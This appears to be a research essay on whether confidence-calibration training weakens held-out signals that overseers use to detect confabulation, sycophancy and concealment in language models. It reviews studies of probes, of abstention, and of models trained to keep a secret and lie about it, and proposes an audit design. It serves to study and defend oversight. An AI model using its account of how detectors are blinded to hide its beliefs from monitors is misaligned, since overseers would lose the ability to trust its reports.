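A developer could also leave the gap out of the reward but train several versions of a model and release the one with the smallest gaps. This puts much less pressure on the gap than rewarding the model for reducing it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates why with a developer whose training methods produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, the training will probably just make that change to misaligned models, and a model that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

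If the developer instead trains models without the test, discards those that fail and starts again, the chance that a model that passes is aligned rises to 50%. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. The test remains informative because no model was trained to pass it. However, only 18% of models pass, so the developer would need to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

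Real developers don't try methods at random, as MacDermott acknowledges. They keep the settings that scored well and vary them, which over many rounds becomes a slow form of training on the score. The reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?* adds that the choice between training on a signal and holding it back depends on two quantities:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one passes)

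Training on a signal may make the test less informative, but it could still give a better result overall if it makes aligned models common enough before the test is applied. The reply also argues that a good test is more useful for finding out which training methods fail, using models that no one intends to release, than for choosing the final model.

For confidence gaps, the formula shows a problem with the test. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model. In 20 of them, stated confidence honestly expresses the internal estimate, and 16 of these pass a test for small gaps. In 30 others, training has raised the internal readings of bad answers to match the stated figures, and all 30 pass. The remaining 50 still have wide gaps and fail. Keeping only the versions that pass raises the share of honest ones from 20% to about 35%. But the gap can't reveal the problem in the 30 faulty versions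 that remain, and the developer has discarded every version in which it would have given a warning.

Using the gap to choose between versions of a model breaks the strict form of the rule, because the gap is then no longer independent evidence about the chosen version. The harm is limited if the developer chooses among only a few versions and measures the gaps on one set of questions. A wide gap on a new question would then still be worth investigating, because the selection didn't train the model to narrow it.

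## Keeping some signals out of training

A developer can also hold some signals out of training, which means never using them for rewards, training labels, data filtering or choosing between model versions. Training then never rewards the model for changing these signals, though they can still change as a side effect.

Five signals are realistic candidates.

| Held-out signal | What it could still catch | Cost | How confidence training could affect it |
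|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to separate data | Doubts that the stated figure leaves out, including about answers the model always repeats | Access to hidden states, and labelled examples | Moves or erases what the probe reads |
| Agreement across samples | Confabulated answers, which vary | About 20 extra responses per question | Makes the model repeat one answer more often |
| Fresh conversation, or the answer presented as the user's | Answers that changed under pressure, and confidence that depends on who gave the answer | One or two extra queries | Changes how the model rates any answer |
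| Choice to abstain | Answers the model won't stand by | One extra query | Changes an internal state that affects both the choice and the report |
| Earlier saved model | Confidence that rose during training without good reason | Storing and running a second model | Only through the answers it has to judge |

### Probes that training never used

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a model against some probes and tested it with others. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and had it reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 replies to predict that label from one layer's hidden states.

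They used the probes in two kinds of training. For DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe picked the least and most toxic as the pair. In a comparison run, the text classifier picked the pairs instead. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the toxic comments, while a penalty discouraged hidden states that the probe classified as toxic.

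After training, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes they had trained against, two held-out probes, and two new probes fitted to the trained model. The last three columns show AUROC for detecting toxic replies. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
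| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the probe that supplied the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty, while the held-out probes lost only 0.010. New probes reached 0.973, so the hidden states still contained the information. Wehner and Fritz conclude that an overseer who can refit probes gains little from keeping several out of training.

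The DPO results support that conclusion less well, because the new probes did slightly worse than the held-out ones in both probe-based runs and much worse in the classifier run. The classifier run is also the closest to confidence training with RLCR, since both score only the model's output. It didn't train against any probe, yet held-out and new probes had their lowest scores in that run, so keeping a probe out of training evidently doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterward.

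The toxic replies that remained after the classifier run may have been borderline cases that any probe would find hard. Each result comes from a single training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 comments, so the small differences are weak evidence. Toxicity is easy to study because a classifier can label the text, and those labels give an overseer the examples needed to refit a probe. Concealed knowledge can't be labeled from the text in this way, so an overseer would lack those examples.

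*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a later study of harmfulness and honesty, also found that new probes could detect the target property about as well after training as before. This is encouraging because the study kept refitting its probes during training, and Nanda had feared that refitting might make hidden states unreadable.

### How long an old probe lasts

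Refitting a probe takes time and labelled examples, so an overseer would prefer to reuse an existing one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The direction that separated harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.03 on the original set of prompts and 0.06 on another.

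*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the opposite for models still in training: probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Correcting for rotation recovered about half of the drop, and recovering the rest required a more complicated realignment. How much a model is still changing probably matters more than the fact that it has been trained. Confidence training usually starts from a finished model, which is closer to the situation Tsatsos studied, but a probe for harmful requests detects something much more obvious than concealment.

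An overseer may be able to protect a probe from the effects of training by choosing where in the text to apply it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judgments such as whether a person or an AI had written a text. Where the change could be traced, post-training mostly affected the positions after the text, where the model forms its judgment. The states over the text itself mattered less, especially in the later layers. This suggests using two confidence probes, one over the words of the answer and one where the model states its confidence.

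### Asking the model again

Training can change how often a model's sampled answers agree, even if the reward doesn't measure agreement. Under RLCR, the expected reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right, so training may make the model give the same answer in more of its samples.

Suppose the model gave the same name for a bridge's designer in 11 of 20 samples before training and gives it in 18 of 20 afterwards. The rise is appropriate if such answers are now right more often. An overseer can check this on questions with known answers by comparing how often answers given in about 18 of 20 samples are right before and after training. If their accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the old alarm threshold now lets more errors through.

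An overseer can test for sycophancy by repeating the question in a fresh conversation without the user's opinion and checking whether the answer changes. Good evidence from the user could also explain a change, so a second query should include the evidence but leave out the opinion. Both queries work on closed models.

The overseer can also change who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's. They measured confidence in three ways. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, measured confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared to be the model's own.

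| Measure | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Stated in words | 0.268 | 0.222 |

The same pattern appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and open-ended questions. Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, since a model that deferred to users would rate their answers more highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it.

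They recommend presenting the answer as the user's, which also reduced calibration error. Part of that improvement was almost automatic, because the main test tried all four options for each question. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and anything that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced the error. But the drop in confidence wasn't wholly uniform. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's.

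An overseer could use the difference between the two readings as a warning. If confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.60 when the answer is presented as someone else's, some of the 0.95 came from the model treating the answer as its own, not from evidence. However, confidence training probably affects this signal more than the other candidates, because the signal relies on the same ability to rate answers that the training targets. A model that has learned to state 0.60 for everything will probably do so in a fresh conversation too. P(True) would be somewhat safer, since the training doesn't reward it.

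### Letting the model decline to answer

A model's choices might reveal uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence in the first round, measured from token probabilities, predicted its later abstentions, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty or any other factor they tested.

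One experiment tested whether confidence causes abstention by pushing Gemma 3 27B's hidden states along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

The causal evidence is weaker than that swing suggests. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues defined high confidence as a large difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A direction built from that difference could affect abstention directly, not only through confidence. In a further analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining.

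Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, came to a much less hopeful result. They told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would cost λ points and abstaining would score 0. If a model has confidence c in its answer, answering pays only when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.91. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is 0.99. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were tested on a very hard exam. They almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, although GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was only 0.67. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. Applying the threshold for each penalty to its stated confidence would have raised that score to −0.09. Telling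 the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because confidence can determine which questions a model skips even if the size of a penalty barely affects how many it skips. The prompts also differed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry", while Wang, Zhou and colleagues left the models to work out a confidence threshold from the penalty.

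To use abstention as a signal, an overseer would therefore need to find a prompt that produces a moderate rate of abstention before training, and use exactly the same prompt afterwards. If a model answers every question, abstention provides no information about its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

Even a good prompt may not catch many errors. In Kumaran's study of readiness to commit, non-reasoning models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every test, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. Pushing Gemma 4's hidden states along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. If training alters that direction, the model's stated confidence and how often it abstains may change together.

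### An earlier model as judge

Confidence training can't alter a model that the developer has already saved. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model, the version from before any chat training, to score the finished model's answers. The confidence score is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question.

On trivia questions, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 0.173 to 0.031, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 0.341 to 0.112. On a harder set of search questions, the errors remained large, at 0.246 and 0.316. Across the five datasets and three model families, the method's calibration error was 43% lower than that of the best alternative that needed no answer key.

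Base models make useful judges because later training tends to worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the calibration error of answer probabilities by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. *SupportCal* (2026) also describes base models as generally better calibrated than the versions trained further from them.

An overseer should also keep the version of the model saved just before confidence training began, to isolate the effect of that training. Suppose both versions assess whether the answer "the bridge can carry heavier lorries" is true. If the trained model's P(True) is 0.9 and the saved model's is 0.1, training has raised the internal measure. This disagreement is a reason to check the answer, but it doesn't prove a fault, because the model may have learned something relevant. If both versions share a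 misconception about the bridge, both values will be high and the comparison won't reveal the error.

Tan, Yang and colleagues also built a version that needs less compute. Instead of running the whole base model, it translates the trained model's hidden states into the base model's form. Its calibration was nearly as good, but confidence training can change the hidden states it starts from, so it loses the main advantage of using a saved model. Both methods require the earlier model's weights, which only the developer has if the model is closed.

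### Why held-out signals can fail together

Two signals kept out of training can still depend on each other and on stated confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues fitted probes to Gemma 3's hidden states from just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% in stated confidence, and neither measure added much to what the hidden states contained. Both measures seem to partly reflect one richer internal state. An error in that state could affect stated confidence, token probabilities and the choice to abstain at the same time.

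Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a second check. If two signals each miss a share m of bad answers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each signal misses 20% of bad answers (m = 0.2) and the misses are independent, both signals miss 4 of every 100 bad answers. If the misses have a correlation ρ of 0.5, both miss 12. An overseer can estimate ρ from test cases with known answers, and should prefer a mediocre second signal that fails on different cases from the first to a better one that fails on the same cases.

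Signals can also share a mistake because they were trained on the same kind of data. In one of Laubrock's experiments, fine-tuning a model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts made it better at judging whether a human or an AI had written newspaper and textbook passages. But it reversed the model's judgments of chat messages, so that the model tended to call the human ones AI-written. A probe fitted to news texts in the original model made the same mistake. An overseer who used that probe to check the fine-tuned model's judgments of chat messages would have found that the two agreed, although both were wrong. A probe for confidence should therefore be trained on different kinds of questions from those used to train the model, as well as different examples.

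A signal can also leak into training through the people who see it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true detection AUROC of 0.75, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.79 on average, and the team may credit its recipe for a result that was due to luck. If the team keeps varying that recipe and measuring again, it slowly ends up training on the score, a problem MacDermott acknowledges. Dropping a dataset because the held-out probe gave a bad result has the same effect.

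Measuring a signal is useful only if the overseer acts on bad results, but acting on them can leak information about the signal into training. To limit this leak, a separate team can hold the test cases and report only whether a version of the model passed. The team should also record every use of the signal and replace the test cases once a result has changed the training.

### Detectors on models that learned to lie

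Refitting a detector helps only if its training examples resemble the failure the overseer wants to catch. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this by training 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. One version treated the user as female, using feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

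Earlier experiments often couldn't show whether a model was lying or had just learned to produce a false sentence. The backdoored models that reported high belief in their false answers may be an example. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning contained the true belief. For the models with a belief about gender or a habit of underperforming at maths, they also checked that the belief affected new tasks.

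They fitted three detectors separately to each model. The first was a probe on the model's statements. The second was a probe on the hidden state at the model's reply to "did you lie?" The third used the model's probabilities of answering yes and no to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the lies and the honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives medians.

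| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, lies on instruction | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Training to lie didn't cause all of this decline. The first and third detectors were already close to chance when Cooney and colleagues only instructed the original models to hide the user's gender, so they seem to work poorly on this kind of secret. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version and got worse only on the trained one, which is the best evidence here that training itself can weaken a detector.

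Some of the loss also came from the alarm threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations and no longer suited the scores. The probe on statements still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, well above chance, but its balanced accuracy at that threshold was 0.52.

The detectors were newly fitted to each model, but on simpler falsehoods that the model was instructed to state, such as which country a city is in. Fitting a detector to such examples doesn't train it to recognize a secret that the model was trained to keep. A fourth method, in which another model read the written reasoning, reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret, which gave this method an advantage.

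None of these models had confidence training. The results show that a detector can work well on lies a model is instructed to tell and still be nearly useless on lies it learned to tell in training, so an audit of confidence training has to include both kinds.

### An audit before and after confidence training

An audit would start before training, when the overseer fixes the signals by writing down the prompts, the number of samples, the layer and position of each probe, the alarm thresholds and the result that would count as a failure. The signals should cover different weaknesses, for example a probe over the answer, agreement across 20 samples, P(True) in a fresh conversation and a saved model. Nobody involved in training should see the readings until training ends.

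The overseer then builds test cases in which the failure is known, each with a matched case that should pass.

| Failure | Case the signals should catch | Matched case that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | A wrong answer to an obscure question, on which the model's samples varied | A right answer to an equally obscure question |
| Sycophancy | The model answers correctly by itself, then adopts the user's wrong answer without being given a reason | The model adopts a correct answer that the user suggests |
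| Concealment | A model trained to keep a secret denies it | The same model truthfully denies knowing something similar |

The concealment cases can follow the design of Cooney and colleagues, whose model had a secret belief about the user's gender and also answered questions about the user's age and hair colour. The developer first has to train the secret into a copy of the model and check that the belief affects other tasks. Both kinds of training described below then start from that copy. If the model begins to reveal the secret during training, the overseer should count that as an improvement in honesty, separately from any change in detection.

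The developer trains two versions of each starting model. Training rewards one version for correct answers and accurate stated confidence. The control gets the same questions, prompts and number of updates, but training rewards it only for correct answers. It still gives a confidence figure, so the two versions differ only in whether training rewards that figure. Several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance.

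The overseer measures detection in the starting model and in both trained versions. Each version should judge its own new answers and a fixed set of saved answers. Without the fixed set, a signal might appear to weaken only because the model has stopped making the easy mistakes.

The overseer tests each probe in three ways: with its old threshold, with a new threshold, and against a newly fitted probe. If a new threshold restores detection, the scores have only shifted. If only a new probe restores it, the information has moved within the hidden states. If the new probe also does worse than the control's probe, training has probably removed the information or put it in a form that this kind of probe can't read. The examples used for refitting must be separate from the test cases.

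Suppose the old probe detects concealment with an AUROC of 0.85 before training, 0.82 in the control and 0.70 after confidence training. The confidence reward accounts for a fall of 0.12, and the rest of the training for 0.03. If a new probe reaches 0.84 on the confidence-trained model, the overseer can replace the old one and continue, but if it reaches only 0.71, most of the warning signal is gone. With 200 concealing answers and 200 honest ones, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.80 is about 0.02, so a fall of 0.03 could come from the choice of test cases, but a fall of 0.12 probably would not.

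The pattern of results would then indicate which of the four outcomes of training had occurred.

| Outcome | Stated confidence | Held-out signals, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| The model now reports its internal estimate | Separates right answers from wrong ones, including different answers to the same question | Detect failures equally well |
| The model has only matched its average accuracy | Better calibrated, but no better at separating right from wrong | Detect failures equally well, and still find weak answers among those with the same stated figure |
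| Training has changed the internal measure | May look accurate on checkable questions | P(True), agreement or probe readings rise on bad answers, while the saved model's readings of the same answers stay low |
| Misleading content has moved into wording or omissions | Accurate for each claim | Look normal, but readers draw more false conclusions from the response than from the control's |

To test for the last outcome, the overseer would show responses from both versions to people or a separate model, then ask factual questions to see what the responses led them to believe.

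The results may also differ by type of failure. A probe might still detect confabulation but no longer detect concealment, so the overseer should report the three sets of cases separately. If detection falls by the same amount in the confidence-trained model and the control, the confidence reward isn't the cause, and removing it wouldn't restore the signal.
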